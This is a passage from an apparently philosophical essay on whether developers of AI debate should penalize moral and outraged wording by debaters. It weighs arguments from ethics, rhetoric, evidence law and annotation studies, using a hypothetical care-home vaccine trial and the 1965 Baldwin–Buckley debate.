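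A developer can't wait for philosophers to settle this, and may not need to, because the judge doesn't gain on either view from never seeing the word "exploiting." If Väyrynen is right, a debater could say, "The hospital is exploiting the residents, and I leave it to you whether that makes the trial wrong." The judge then gets the description and a warning not to assume that the trial is wrong. If Kyle is right, the sentence will sound odd, but the judge still gets the description.

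### Testing "exploits" in the care home

The most careful neutral sentence about the trial so far was "The hospital will test the vaccine on residents who are unable to refuse, and most of the benefit will go to other people." We can treat it as a proposed definition of exploitation and look for counterexamples, as Little does with cruelty.

Few people would call it exploitation when a four-year-old gives bone marrow to a sick sister, though the child can't meaningfully refuse and the benefit goes to someone else. A loan shark who charges a desperate borrower ruinous interest is a standard example of an exploiter, though the borrower could have refused and may even be better off with the loan. So the neutral sentence wrongly includes the transplant and misses the loan. We could add clauses about family ties and fair prices, but "fair" is the kind of moral word we were trying to avoid.

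Hare's side has a strong answer. The judge doesn't need a definition of exploitation, because the motion concerns a single trial. The debater can describe that trial in as much detail as the length limit allows, including who chose these residents and whether healthy volunteers were available. Shapelessness concerns what all exploitative acts have in common, so it doesn't imply that any one of them is hard to describe. The judge also isn't much like McDowell's outsider, since most judges understand exploitation. The penalty restricts only the debaters' vocabulary, so a judge who hears a full description can still conclude, unprompted, that the trial is exploitative.

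The debater can also spell out the comparisons that "exploits" suggests. From the 1950s to the early 1970s, researchers at Willowbrook, a New York institution for children with intellectual disabilities, deliberately infected some of the children with hepatitis. The researchers argued that most of the children would have caught it there anyway. A judge will probably learn more from this comparison than from the word "exploits", and the opponent can dispute it by pointing out differences between the cases.

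On this test, a debater with enough space can do without the word. But a rewriting model that handles moral words without regard to their point resembles McDowell's outsider. To choose which facts to keep, the model has to identify the ones that make the trial exploitative. A model that writes only "Participants are enrolled without consent" has kept the wrong fact. A better model would keep the right facts, but only by judging for itself what is unfair about the trial. The judge would then be relying on that judgment without knowing it.

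Some moral theories also need thick terms in their principles. Rosalind Hursthouse, a leading virtue ethicist, holds that the right act is the one a virtuous person would characteristically do. Her guidance for everyone else consists of rules such as "Do what is honest" and "Do not do what is cruel", so "cruel" is part of the principle itself. To treat her fairly, even the penalty that a Kantian could accept would have to allow thick terms in principles. It could then hardly forbid the debater to say that the principle applies to the hospital.

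### Baldwin and Buckley at the Cambridge Union

Even if a debater could restate every moral claim calmly, the angry version might still have some merit. *The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan, 2018), the best-known recent defence of political anger, opens with a debate between two people.

In 1965 the Black American novelist and essayist James Baldwin debated William F. Buckley Jr., the founder of the conservative magazine *National Review*, at the Cambridge Union, a student debating society. The motion was "The American dream has been achieved at the expense of the American Negro". Baldwin spoke first. He said that he had picked the cotton and built the railroads "under someone else's whip, for nothing", and spoke of "the violation of my women and the murder of my children". He called all of this a matter of historical record.

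Buckley agreed that the situation was "dastardly" and didn't try to refute the history, but he asked, "What in fact shall we do about it?" He argued that Black Americans should avoid the cynicism and despair he heard in Baldwin and use the opportunities in America. He said that if it came to a radical confrontation, his side would fight "on beaches and on hills and on mountains and on landing grounds". The students voted for Baldwin's side by about three to one.

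A penalty on moralized wording would have affected the two speakers differently. Most of Baldwin's strongest lines contain no moral vocabulary. He describes cotton, railroads and a whip, and much of their force comes from the word "I", because he grew up in Harlem and was speaking for his ancestors. But a detector would flag "violation" and "murder". "Murder" is a thick term that means, roughly, an unjustified killing. If a rewriting model changed it to "killing", Baldwin would no longer be saying that anyone had done wrong, which was the point of mentioning the children.

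The penalty would have removed "dastardly", the word Buckley used to concede Baldwin's point, without weakening his argument. His question about what to do next and his threat to fight on the beaches are both in neutral wording. A detector of moral words would also miss his joke that Baldwin had put on a British accent for the evening, which implied that Baldwin's anger was an act. The penalty would therefore have removed part of an accurate accusation and left the threat and the sneer in place.

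One debate can't show that penalties generally favour speakers like Buckley. A segregationist who raged about betrayal in the same hall would have been penalized far more than Baldwin. But the debate does show that a speaker can be hostile and manipulative while using neutral language.

### Apt anger and affective injustice

Buckley's advice is a version of the counterproductivity objection. According to this objection, people should give up anger because it makes things worse, even when the injustice is real. The Stoic philosopher Seneca held a similar view, and well-meaning friends of angry people often repeat it.

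Srinivasan grants, for the sake of argument, that anger usually makes things worse, but replies that we can still ask whether it is apt. If a friend is angry because you were late again, you can dispute whether your lateness wronged them. But suppose an unfaithful lover says, "You shouldn't get angry, because it's just going to make me cheat more." That may be true, but it is beside the point, and saying it gives the other person a second reason to be angry.

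Srinivasan doesn't fully define apt anger, but she gives several conditions for it. There must have been a real moral violation. The angry person must know about it, and must be angry because of it and in proportion to it. Someone who discovers that a friend lied about enjoying a meal, and stays furious for life, meets every condition except proportion.

Srinivasan compares apt anger to the appreciation of beauty. A person can know a painting is beautiful without being able to appreciate it. Likewise, a person could know about every injustice, do everything morality requires, and feel nothing. Srinivasan thinks this person has done nothing wrong but is missing something of value. She also thinks anger communicates, because it calls on other people to share in appreciating the injustice.

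If Srinivasan is right, people whose apt anger would make their own situation worse must choose between two valuable things, responding fittingly to the injustice and trying to improve their lives. She calls this affective injustice, because the victims of one injustice face the choice through no fault of their own. She adds that those who advise calm tend to treat the bad effects of anger as fixed, when those effects often depend on how other people choose to react.

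Developers who deduct reward for outrage language would be choosing to react this way. They could hardly defend the deduction by saying that debaters who use such language lose, since the deduction would be one of the reasons they lose.

Srinivasan objects to the possible reply that people may feel as angry as they like, provided they don't show it. For many people, she argues, a raised voice is part of being angry, so this is like permission to take a pound of flesh without any blood. She thinks the same may be true of the stinging rhetoric of a speaker like Baldwin. Hildebrand and Jackson (2025) disagree in *Reframing Affective Injustice*, partly because people express anger so differently in different places. They cite the philosopher Owen Flanagan, who reports that Americans associate anger with shouting, Belgians associate it with withdrawing, and Japanese people commonly meet it with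 smiles and nods. If the expression varies that much, many people can probably feel angry and act calmly.

Srinivasan returned to the Cambridge debate when Stephen Law interviewed her for *The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan and Law, 2025), which shares its title with her paper. She said that Buckley, who defended segregation, had no interest in giving Baldwin useful advice, and that he called Black anger counterproductive because he knew how productive it was. She also stressed that plenty of anger isn't apt, such as anger at migrants for hardship they didn't cause.

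Even if all of this is correct, it would show only that Baldwin was entitled to be angry and to sound angry, not that sounding angry helped the students understand the motion. A widow's grief at a murder trial is entirely apt, but it isn't evidence of whether the defendant is the killer.

### What angry speech might teach a listener

In *Rage Inside the Machine*, Lepoutre accepts that apt anger has value in itself but points out that other considerations can outweigh that value. For example, if Abraham Lincoln's rage would really have prevented the abolition of slavery, he should have kept it to himself. Lepoutre therefore tries to show that angry speech can also benefit the people who hear it.

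The process begins with emotional contagion. People unconsciously copy each other's voices, faces and postures, and come to feel some of each other's emotions. An audience that catches a speaker's anger then imagines the speaker's situation while feeling that anger. Lepoutre makes two claims about what the audience can learn in that state.

One claim is that anger directs attention to features that may make a situation unjust, much as fear makes a person walking home at night notice the empty street, the missing lights and the footsteps behind. Lepoutre's political example is Malcolm X's 1964 speech "The Ballot or the Bullet", which described life for Black Americans as an "American nightmare". A listener might have thought of each lost job or denied vote as a separate misfortune, but the angry speech presented them as a pattern, which suggested that the institutions themselves were at fault.

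The other claim is that anger can alert people to wrongs they have no concept for yet. Lepoutre thinks we can sense more kinds of injustice than we can describe, just as we can see more shades of blue than we can name. A male colleague repeatedly made unwanted sexual advances to Carmita Wood. She was indignant but couldn't explain what was wrong with his behaviour. By discussing such reactions in a group, she and others developed the concept of sexual harassment, which then helped them recognize other cases.

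Lepoutre finds both effects in the writings of Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and became a leading abolitionist. Douglass recalled that as he learned to read, he came to hate slavery itself and "not its mere incidents". His owners at the time treated him fairly well, but he saw that owning him was wrong regardless. William Lloyd Garrison, a white abolitionist, heard Douglass's first public speech and wrote that his perception of the outrage of slavery had become "far more clear than ever".

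These cases are striking, but they provide little evidence about listeners. Douglass and Wood were learning from their own anger. Garrison was a listener, but he already opposed slavery, and people can feel that they see more clearly when they don't. Lepoutre's other listener is Dan Quayle, a Republican vice-president, who said that Malcolm X's autobiography had let him see racial hatred from its author's perspective. Quayle is a stronger example because he wasn't a natural ally, but a reader might have learned as much from the events in the book as from its tone. Lepoutre says that the balance of good and bad effects is partly a matter for social scientists.

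The process might also be weaker in AI debate, because an AI judge or a person reading a transcript has only the words. Douglass roared and waved his arms, and one of the studies Lepoutre cites found that loud, fast speech makes listeners angrier.

People can often explain calmly what they discovered through anger. Douglass could say calmly that a kind owner still wrongs the people he owns, once he had understood it. After Wood's group had the phrase "sexual harassment", other people could learn it without first being furious. But the phrase is itself moralized, so a penalty on moralized wording would discourage a debater from using it. Wood's case is therefore better evidence for allowing moral words than for allowing outrage.

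Lepoutre also has to explain how anger could teach people about an injustice that they don't already believe in. Lepoutre answers that anger spreads from person to person without conscious evaluation, so a listener can catch the anger first and notice the injustice afterwards. That answers the objection, but it should worry anyone who designs debates, because a listener could catch anger from a dishonest debater in the same way. Lepoutre replies to a similar worry about demagogues that calm speakers also mislead people, with jargon and deceptive statistics, and nobody proposes to ban calm argument. That is fair, but a developer could discourage both outrage and needless jargon.

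### Nussbaum, Pettigrove and Paytas against anger

In *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016), Martha Nussbaum objects to anger mainly because it normally includes a wish for payback, and payback doesn't undo the wrong. She also thinks anger breeds mistrust and makes its targets defensive. She makes an exception for what she calls transition-anger, whose whole content is "How outrageous. Something should be done about that."

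Much of this concerns people who have to go on living together, whereas the judge of a debate doesn't have to cooperate with the hospital. But the point about payback does apply. Anger is directed at a person as well as an act, and the motion is only about the act. "These doctors should be ashamed" invites the judge to think about the doctors' characters. Decent doctors could propose an impermissible trial, and a judge who wants to punish them may assess their characters instead of whether the trial is permissible.

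Glen Pettigrove's objection is more serious for AI debate. In a 2012 paper on meekness, he drew on psychological research to argue that angry people notice the hostile features of a situation more than its other features, which makes them angrier, and that they respond less to evidence against their view. Lepoutre answers that other people's calm speech can supply what angry speech obscures. Open for Debate's *Should We Publicly Express Anger?* (2019) likewise argues that the public needed both Malcolm X and Martin Luther King.

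AI debate looks well suited to this division of labour, because an opponent always replies. But if Pettigrove is right, a judge who has just read an angry speech is in a poor state to take in the reply. Lepoutre also answers that fixating on a grave injustice may be the lesser evil when most people are ignoring it. That is plausible for the United States in the 1850s, but much harder to assume in a debate that developers hold because they don't know which side is right. The psychological evidence is also more mixed than Pettigrove's summary suggests. A study he mentions in a footnote found that anger can counteract people's preference for information that supports what they already believe.

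Pettigrove's example of moral opposition without anger is a letter Lincoln wrote to a political opponent in 1860. Lincoln said of slavery that "we think it is wrong and ought to be restricted", and added that neither side had reason to be angry with the other. The letter shows that a person can oppose slavery without outrage language. But it is full of moral language, and without "wrong" and "ought" it would hardly state a position.

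In *Aptness Isn’t Enough*, a reply to Srinivasan, Paytas (2022) accepts that anger can represent a wrong accurately but denies that we need anger to appreciate the wrong. For Paytas, someone who feels deep compassion for the victims, strongly disapproves of what happened and demands an apology already appreciates it fully. When the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius was preparing to fight a general who had betrayed him, he told his troops that he hoped to show the man mercy, yet nobody could have concluded that he approved of the betrayal.

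Paytas adds that accuracy doesn't justify an emotion. A man who envies his neighbour's wealth may be right that the neighbour is richer, but most of us still think he should try to get over it. On this view, anger always includes some hostility, which is arguably bad in itself. Srinivasan would dispute that anger is always hostile, since people who are angry with a friend may only want the friend to recognize the hurt.

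On affective injustice, Paytas thinks the motives of powerful people who preach calm are irrelevant. Epictetus had been enslaved, and King and Nelson Mandela were targets of racial discrimination, yet all three criticized anger. This is a good answer to the suspicion that every critic of anger is like Buckley. It doesn't answer the claim that the choice itself is unjust, because King could have faced an unjust choice and chosen calm.

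Like Lincoln, the calm people Paytas describes use moral language freely. One of them says, "You really shouldn't have done that." So the critics of anger give a developer some reason to penalize outrage language, but almost no reason to penalize words like "wrong" or "duty".

### A right to express anger

Hildebrand and Jackson try to keep what is right in Srinivasan's view without relying on aptness. They distinguish anger a person merely feels, anger they act on within moral limits, and anger they act on without such limits. They think people have a right to the first two, because no duty forbids them. They conclude that people would probably do better to train themselves out of anger, so the right doesn't depend on anger being useful.

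They give up aptness because nobody can measure it. It is hard to say how angry a person should be about a betrayal, and people differ by temperament and culture. Anger also spills over from one part of life to another. They describe American soldiers who took their anger from the war out on their wives and girlfriends. A rule that allowed only proportionate anger in debates would have the same measurement problem.

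Hildebrand and Jackson also list rival definitions of affective injustice, including an inappropriate demand that someone control their emotions and a refusal to be moved by someone else's apt anger. A penalty in AI debate doesn't clearly fit the first definition, because an AI debater may have no anger to control, and the care-home residents, who might be very angry, aren't taking part in the debate.

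The second definition could apply to quotations. Suppose a resident's daughter has written to the hospital, "You are using my father as a guinea pig." If the deduction for outrage language covers quotations, the debater will learn to leave the letter out or to say only that a relative has objected. The developer's rule would then prevent the judge from being moved by the daughter's anger. The developer could exempt accurate quotations of the people affected. Debaters would no doubt look for the angriest letter in the file, but the opponent could quote families who want the vaccine.

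### Which penalties the two arguments rule out

The argument about meaning is strongest against neutral rewriting, because the rewriting model may lose information that the debater would have kept, and neither the judge nor the debater can correct the mistake. A developer could reduce this risk by letting the debater approve the rewrite, or by telling the model to remove insults but keep words such as "exploits". With those changes, the argument about meaning no longer rules out rewriting.

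If moral language is penalized by a deduction from the debater's reward, the debater can still use "exploits", but will drop it when the deduction is larger than the reward from the votes it wins. The judge loses nothing worth having if the word won those votes through its emotive force. But if it won them by conveying information that no short neutral phrase conveys, the judge loses that information, and the detector can't distinguish between the two cases. This is a good reason to exempt thick terms and plain moral words, but a poor one to exempt "should be ashamed", because the debater could replace that phrase with a reason.

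An instruction to give moral words no weight requires the judge to discard a word's evaluation and keep its description. Hare thought people could do this, but McDowell disagreed. Both could accept a milder instruction to treat a word like "exploits" as a claim that the debater has to support.

Srinivasan's argument rules out fewer penalties. It gives developers a reason not to penalize the quoted words of people who have suffered a wrong. But it can't show that an AI debater's outrage helps the judge, because it defends anger whether or not the anger does any good.

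Lepoutre's argument could count against all three forms of penalty, even if they covered only outrage language, because each would reduce the effect of anger on the judge. Developers could test whether it does by running an experiment, first on a factual question. They would give two groups of judges the same facts, worded calmly for one group and with outrage for the other. If Lepoutre is right, the second group should notice more of the facts that matter. The developers would then have to repeat the experiment with the outraged wording supporting the wrong answer.

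## The case for penalizing only unwarranted moral language

A debater can justifiably say "exploits" after explaining that the residents can't refuse, that some of them will probably die and that other people will benefit. Supporters of a selective penalty would penalize only debaters who use the word without such an explanation.

Moral language is warranted when the facts and reasons a speaker gives support its strength. Manipulative outrage is outrage that a speaker expresses to move the judge, whether or not the facts support it. The selective view seems sensible because hardly anyone would defend manipulative outrage, but it is hard to apply. Someone has to tell warranted language from manipulative outrage in a debate that developers hold because they aren't sure of the answer. Philosophers, lawyers and computational linguists have proposed tests, mostly with human speakers in mind.

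### Four speeches about the trial

Suppose the motion says only that the hospital may run its vaccine trial, so the judge learns about the residents from the debaters. Both debaters have the hospital's file. It shows that the residents can't understand the trial or refuse it, and that the hospital could have found healthy volunteers by waiting two months. The debater against the trial might make any of these speeches:

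- A supported charge: "The residents can't understand the trial or refuse it. Three of them will probably die, and most of the benefit will go to other people. The hospital could have found healthy volunteers in two months. It is exploiting these residents."
- An unsupported charge: "The hospital is exploiting these residents."
- An inflated charge: "Three residents who can't refuse will probably die. This is a massacre, the doctors are butchers, and nobody with a conscience could defend them."

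The debater in favour might calmly say, "The hospital will enrol residents under its usual procedures. The forecast is three deaths among participants and 300 lives saved in the wider population." This could all be true and still leave something out, such as that the usual procedure is for a manager to sign on the residents' behalf.

### Words that take the argument for granted

Aristotle complained in the *Rhetoric* that an accuser who flies into a rage can make the accused look guilty without showing that he did anything. Macagno and Walton (2010), in *The Argumentative Uses of Emotive Language*, develop this complaint into a test for the misuse of emotive words, which lead listeners to judge the things they describe as good or bad. They think arguments about values often need such words, but that a speaker misuses one by using it to hide a step that still needs an argument, or to discourage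 anyone from questioning that step.

One of their examples is "Bob is a traitor." The sentence depends on a factual claim (Bob betrayed his friends' trust), a definition (a traitor is someone who betrays another's trust or is false to a duty) and a value (traitors are bad). The speaker may then conclude that nobody should trust Bob, because people who trust traitors risk betrayal. A listener who accepts "traitor" without thinking has accepted all of this, and may never notice that the factual claim needed evidence.

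To apply the test, a judge would list what must be true for the word to fit, then check whether the other side has granted each item or the speaker has argued for it. The supported charge passes, and the opponent can see what to dispute, such as whether the hospital's advantage is unfair. The inflated charge fails, because "massacre" implies deliberate killing, which nobody has alleged. "Nobody with a conscience could defend them" also condemns the opponent's reply before the judge has heard it. Macagno and Walton find the same fault in the slogan "Right-minded individuals vote for Bob!"

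Whether the unsupported charge should be penalized depends on when the debater makes it. As an opening line, it assumes facts that the judge hasn't heard. In a closing speech, after both sides have discussed consent and volunteers, it may rest entirely on facts the opponent has conceded, so that only the unfairness still needs an argument. A grader therefore can't apply the test to single sentences, the way a word detector would.

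Macagno and Walton's account also covers the calm speech, since they regard a deceptive euphemism as a kind of omission. They borrow examples from George Orwell, who complained that governments bombed defenceless villages and called it "pacification". Listeners expect a speaker to be as specific as the occasion requires, so when they hear a vague word, they assume nothing terrible happened. A judge who hears "usual procedures" may likewise assume that the residents agreed. How misleading this is depends on what the judge expects. Macagno and Walton note that people expect a news report to include all the relevant facts but an advertisement to mention only the favourable ones. An experienced judge might treat a debater's speech more like an advertisement.

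The test is weakest where people disagree about what a word means. Macagno and Walton take a definition to be whatever most speakers of the language accept, and they expect anyone who departs from it to defend the departure. This stops a debater from calling Bob a traitor for doing badly at school, but it also puts the burden of defending a definition on moral reformers. When most people thought a husband couldn't rape his wife, a speaker who rightly called it rape would have had to defend departing from the accepted definition.

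Macagno and Walton's later work gives graders some help with sorting moral terms. *Emotive Meaning in Political Argumentation* (2019) analyses a speech in which Donald Trump called some journalists "scum", "horrible" and "lying". "Horrible" only evaluates, and "scum" is a slur with an evaluation in its definition. "Lying" describes conduct that people usually condemn, so a listener can ask for an example of a lie. By this standard, "exploiting" is much closer to "lying" than to "scum", but the same isn't true of "butchers".

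### Moral grandstanding

Other philosophers look for the fault in the speaker's motive. Tosi and Warmke (2016), in *Moral Grandstanding*, describe a grandstander as someone who contributes to public moral discussion largely to look morally respectable. They count this motive as strong enough if the speaker would be disappointed to learn that nobody was impressed.

Tosi and Warmke list five forms that grandstanding tends to take. Grandstanders pile on, repeating what others have said to join the right side. They ramp up, as when one speaker wants a senator censured, the next wants her removed from office and another suggests criminal charges. They trump up moral problems where none exist, display excessive outrage, and claim that their view is too obvious to need defending. Tosi and Warmke think plenty of injustices deserve outrage, but they worry that if people often show more of it than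 a wrong deserves, listeners will stop treating it as a sign of injustice.

In the Prindle Institute's *Moral Grandstanding with Brandon Warmke* (2021), Warmke describes two speakers responding to young people who may be spreading illness. The first says that the young people could infect their parents and grandparents. The second is "absolutely disgusted that these millennials have so little regard for their elders", and ends with "Do better." The second speaker gives us less information about the danger than the first does, and more about their own reaction.

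A grader could look for the five signs without knowing anyone's motive. The inflated charge shows excessive outrage and presents its conclusion as obvious. The supported charge does neither. The unsupported charge probably passes too, because a short, flat accusation isn't excessive in tone and isn't presented as self-evident. The calm speech contains no moral talk, so it can't be moral grandstanding.

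We can't use motive to distinguish an AI debater that inflates a moral charge from one that supports it, because training gives both the same incentive. Flowerree and Satta (2023) argue in *Moral Grandstanding and the Norms of Moral Discourse* that even with people, we usually can't tell whether someone is grandstanding, because sincere speakers say the same things. They imagine a woman named Neha who supports Black Lives Matter with donations and letters. Neha knows her colleague Divya and shares her politics, but suspects that Divya only tweets about the movement. In fact, Divya does everything Neha does, and tweets because Black friends have told her that silence is complicity.

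Flowerree and Satta recommend responding to people's stated reasons and objecting only to conduct that everyone can see, such as a dismissive tone or an interruption. A debate judge could easily follow this advice, because a remark like "Nobody with a conscience could defend them" is disrespectful regardless of what produced it.

The philosopher Neil Levy goes further and distrusts accusations of grandstanding. He points out that accusing people of "virtue signalling", the popular name for much the same behaviour, moves attention from the wrong they were describing to the people themselves. The accuser can then avoid the moral claim altogether. If grandstanding were penalized, the debater defending the trial could say "My opponent is performing outrage" and never mention consent.

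In "Virtue Signalling Is Virtuous" (2021), Levy also defends the behaviour. When many people confidently condemn something, their numbers and confidence are evidence that it is wrong, so even piling on can inform an audience. Hill and Fanciullo reply in "What's wrong with virtue signaling?" that virtue signalling undermines this evidence, because it makes what people say they believe less reliable. Levy's defence has little force in AI debate in any case, because it concerns many people making up their own minds, and a debater that condemns the trial ten times is still only one debater.

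### Arrogant and resistant anger

In *Passionate Speech*, Tanesini (2021) distinguishes kinds of anger by what the angry person is defending. Arrogant anger is the defensive reaction of people who claim special privileges without justification, and it leads them to intimidate and humiliate anyone who disagrees. Resistant anger is often a source of insight, and people need it to communicate moral demands. Tanesini grants that resistant anger can also be intimidating, so a judge can't identify arrogant anger by how threatening it feels.

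The distinction applies better to anger a debater quotes than to the debater's own. Suppose the file contains the daughter's letter about her father being used as a guinea pig and a note in which the hospital's director writes, "How dare these families question my staff?" The director seems to be claiming a right not to answer questions, while the daughter is demanding protection for her father. Most judges would call his anger arrogant and hers resistant. But they would be relying on a view about what the director is entitled to do, and the debate is about whether he is entitled to run the trial.

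Tanesini's distinction between arrogant and resistant anger doesn't clearly classify the inflated speech. The speech tries to humiliate people who disagree, which resembles arrogant anger. But an AI debater has no privilege of its own to defend in the dispute, and this one is arguing on behalf of people who can't speak for themselves, which resembles resistant anger. The distinction doesn't clearly classify the other speeches either, because they aren't angry.

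### Weighing evidence against prejudice

American courts often face evidence that may both inform a jury and inflame it. Under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, reprinted in Justia's *2013 US Code* (2013), a court can exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusing the issues or misleading the jury substantially outweigh its probative value, meaning how much it helps to prove something that matters.

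Under Rule 403, prejudice counts against evidence only if it is unfair. Nearly all evidence damages one side, and a confession damages the defendant more than almost anything else. According to the treatise section *§ 9.05 Rule 403 "Balancing"*, the drafters used "unfair prejudice" to mean "an undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis". The UNC School of Government's *Prejudice, Confusion, Waste of Time* (2021), a guide to North Carolina's version of the rule, gives anger, sympathy and fear as examples of an improper basis.

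The Supreme Court refined the test in *Old Chief v. United States* (1997). The defendant, on trial for possessing a gun as a convicted felon, offered to admit the conviction. Prosecutors wanted to tell the jury that the crime was an assault that had caused serious injury. The Court ruled for the defendant by five votes to four, because his admission proved everything the prosecutors needed without tempting jurors to convict him for being violent. By this reasoning, the value of a moral word depends partly on what else the debater could have said. But the Court also held that prosecutors may normally prove their case with vivid evidence instead of bare admissions, because "a syllogism is not a story". A debater could cite that to defend describing the residents in some detail.

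Rule 403 governs evidence, so it applies to word choice in a debate only by analogy. A grader applying it would strike "butchers" and "massacre", which stir up anger without proving anything about the trial, and would keep the sentence about three deaths. The grader would also keep "exploiting" in the supported speech, and probably even without that support, because the rule favors admitting evidence and one mild accusation isn't dangerous enough to exclude. The calm speech could count as misleading, but striking it would be an odd remedy, because the judge needs an additional fact and the rule can only remove material.

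The analogy also fails on what counts as an improper basis for a decision. Under the law, a defendant's violent character is irrelevant to whether he owned a gun, but no comparable rule establishes whether sympathy for a frightened resident is a distraction from the moral question or part of understanding it.

Striking a word also poses a practical problem, because the debate judge has already read it. Courts try to avoid this by keeping excluded evidence from the jury. The UNC School of Government advises courts to consider a milder remedy before exclusion, such as instructing jurors how to treat the evidence, but Pace University's *Emotional Influence in the Courtroom* argues that these instructions are ineffective. If so, a developer would need a separate model to screen each speech before the judge sees it.

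### Can people agree on what is excessive?

Any such model would have to learn from examples. *Modeling Appropriate Language in Argumentation* (Ziegenbein, Lange and colleagues, 2023) provides an early set. It introduces fourteen labels for inappropriate language, which three annotators applied to 2,191 arguments from debate sites, question-and-answer forums and reviews.

The label "excessive intensity" covers emotions that are "unnecessarily strong for the discussed issue". "Emotional deception" covers emotions that a speaker uses "as deceptive tricks to win, derail, or end the discussion", including threats, personal attacks and appeals to pity or popularity. The inflated charge would probably get both labels. The other three speeches would probably get neither, because the scheme omits most logical faults and has no label for a claim that merely lacks support.

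For each of these two labels, all three annotators agreed on 82% of the arguments. That figure is high partly because most of the arguments had neither fault, and people who seldom use a label will usually agree by not using it. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.27 for excessive intensity and 0.36 for emotional deception, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

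The published counts show that the annotators rarely agreed on which arguments had a fault. At least one annotator found excessive intensity in 402 arguments. All three found none in the remaining 1,789, which make up nearly all of the 82% on which they agreed, so all three can have found it in at most about 18. At least one annotator found emotional deception in 427 arguments, and all three found it in 20 to 45 of them.

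Becker and colleagues' annotators had an agreement score of 0.71 on whether a passage was moralizing at all. The studies used different texts, so the comparison is rough, but people seem to find it much easier to recognize moral language than to agree that there is too much of it. A selective penalty depends on the harder judgment, so it may well be less consistent than the general penalty it is supposed to improve on.

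Ziegenbein and colleagues counted an argument as faulty if even one annotator objected, an approach they considered consistent with accommodating minorities. A developer who deducts reward for moral language might prefer to do so only when every grader objects. The penalty would then apply very rarely, which could be acceptable for a rule aimed at clear abuses.

They also trained DeBERTa, a small language model by current standards, to apply the labels. On excessive intensity it scored 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.45 for random guessing and 0.73 for an average annotator. When they withheld the topic, the score fell only to 0.68, which is odd because judging whether an emotion is too strong for an issue requires knowing the issue. Ziegenbein and colleagues suggest that the argument may often reveal the topic. But the model still scored 0.64 when they shuffled all the words,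 so much of its success must have come from vocabulary alone.

In 2024, Ziegenbein and other researchers trained a larger model to rewrite inappropriate arguments while keeping most of their content, using classifiers of this kind to provide the reward. Today's models are much better than DeBERTa at reading an argument in context, so they could imitate the annotators more closely, but the annotators would still disagree with one another.

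### Where the tests disagree

Tanesini's distinction gives no clear verdict on any of the four speeches. The other tests give these:

| Speech | Hidden premises | Signs of grandstanding | Rule 403 | Appropriateness labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported charge | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Unsupported charge | Penalize, unless the support is already on record | Allow | Probably allow | Allow |
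| Inflated charge | Penalize | Penalize | Strike the accusations, keep the facts | Penalize |
| Calm omission | Penalize | Allow | Possibly strike as misleading | Allow |

All four tests distinguish the supported charge from the inflated one, as most readers would. The tests give different results for the unsupported charge and the calm omission, which can't be judged by tone. Tosi and Warmke's signs and the appropriateness labels identify excess, while Macagno and Walton's test identifies missing argument, which can occur in any tone.

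A developer therefore has to decide whether inflated language or missing argument is the worse fault. For a judge who knows less than the debaters, missing argument is probably worse. The judge can at least learn from the inflated speech that the residents can't refuse. After hearing only the calm speech, the judge won't know there is a question about consent, and a penalty for excess wouldn't correct that omission.

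The tests could also give different results for a furious but well-supported speech. Suppose the debater gives every fact in the supported charge and ends with "This is monstrous." Macagno and Walton's test would probably allow it, since the debater has stated the grounds, and Srinivasan might call the anger apt. Annotators would surely disagree about whether it was excessive.

### Does the grader have to answer the moral question first?

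To decide whether "exploiting" is warranted, a grader seems to need to know whether the hospital is taking unfair advantage of the residents, which is most of what the debate is about. Only a grader who already knows the answer can apply the penalty reliably, and that grader doesn't need the debate.

Some of the tests are circular in this way by definition. Trumping up means insisting on a moral problem where none exists, so if the trial is permissible, even the supported charge counts as trumping up. Excessive intensity means too much emotion for the issue. A grader who thinks only the number of lives matters will find almost any anger excessive when a trial saves 297 more people than it kills. That grader would regularly penalize the debater arguing against the trial, while sincerely believing the penalties were about tone.

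Supporters of the selective view can reply that a grader can check much of what a moral word implies without settling the moral question. If Bob never betrayed anyone, calling him a "traitor" is unwarranted whatever we think of treachery. Likewise, "exploiting" implies that somebody gains from the residents' vulnerability. If the file showed that healthy volunteers had filled every place in the trial and that the hospital was only offering the residents the finished vaccine, the word would be unwarranted on any moral theory.

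A grader can catch false charges of exploitation even if philosophers can't define "exploitation" in neutral words and the grader therefore has no complete list of things to check. The grader only needs to know some of the conditions that any exploitation must meet, and to find that the case under debate fails one of them.

Proportion is harder to check, but not impossible. A massacre is the deliberate killing of many people, while the hospital expects three deaths that it would prefer to avoid, so a Kantian and a utilitarian can agree that the word doesn't fit. A grader could also ask whether the debater has stronger words left for something worse. A debater who had already used "massacre" and "butchers" would have none left if the hospital had poisoned every resident on purpose.

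These checks no longer help once everyone agrees on the facts and the meanings of the words. A grader cannot show that the trial is "troubling" but not "monstrous" without taking a moral position, so a fair penalty could not apply to the choice between those words. Demands for support must also stop somewhere. The principle that people must consent to serious risks may be as basic as the opponent's assumption that saving more lives is better. A grader who demanded a reason for the principle would also have to demand one for the assumption, which is easy to overlook because debaters seldom state it.

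A developer could guard against a biased grader by using two graders, one that assumes for the sake of argument that the trial is permissible and one that assumes it isn't. The debater would lose reward only if both found the charge unsupported. The supported charge should go unpenalized, because even a grader who assumes that the trial is permissible can see which facts the charge relies on, but both graders should find "massacre" unsupported.

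Another option is to grade a word only if the opponent challenges it. Macagno and Walton hold that a challenge to a loaded word puts the burden of proof on the speaker, who must then show that its assumptions are acceptable. In a debate, the speaker would have one turn to supply the support and would be penalized only for failing to do so. A debater who had said only "The hospital is exploiting these residents" could answer with the facts about consent and volunteers, and the judge would then have both the charge and its support. Challengers would need to give something up for each challenge, or debaters would challenge every adjective to use up each other's space. An opponent could also challenge the phrase "usual procedures" in the calm speech, since anyone who had read the hospital's file would know to ask whether the residents had agreed.

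## Whether moral and emotional wording misleads judges

Penalizing moral language restricts debaters, so a developer who does it should have evidence that such language makes judges' verdicts worse. Showing that it changes verdicts isn't enough, because a word such as "exploits" may change them for a good reason. To show that wording misleads judges, an experimenter has to keep the facts fixed, change the wording, and check whether judges get more answers wrong.

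Nobody seems to have run an experiment that directly tests whether moral language misleads judges in AI debates. The closest studies changed some other feature of a debate, or changed emotional wording outside debates.

### Rhetoric in debates about a known culprit

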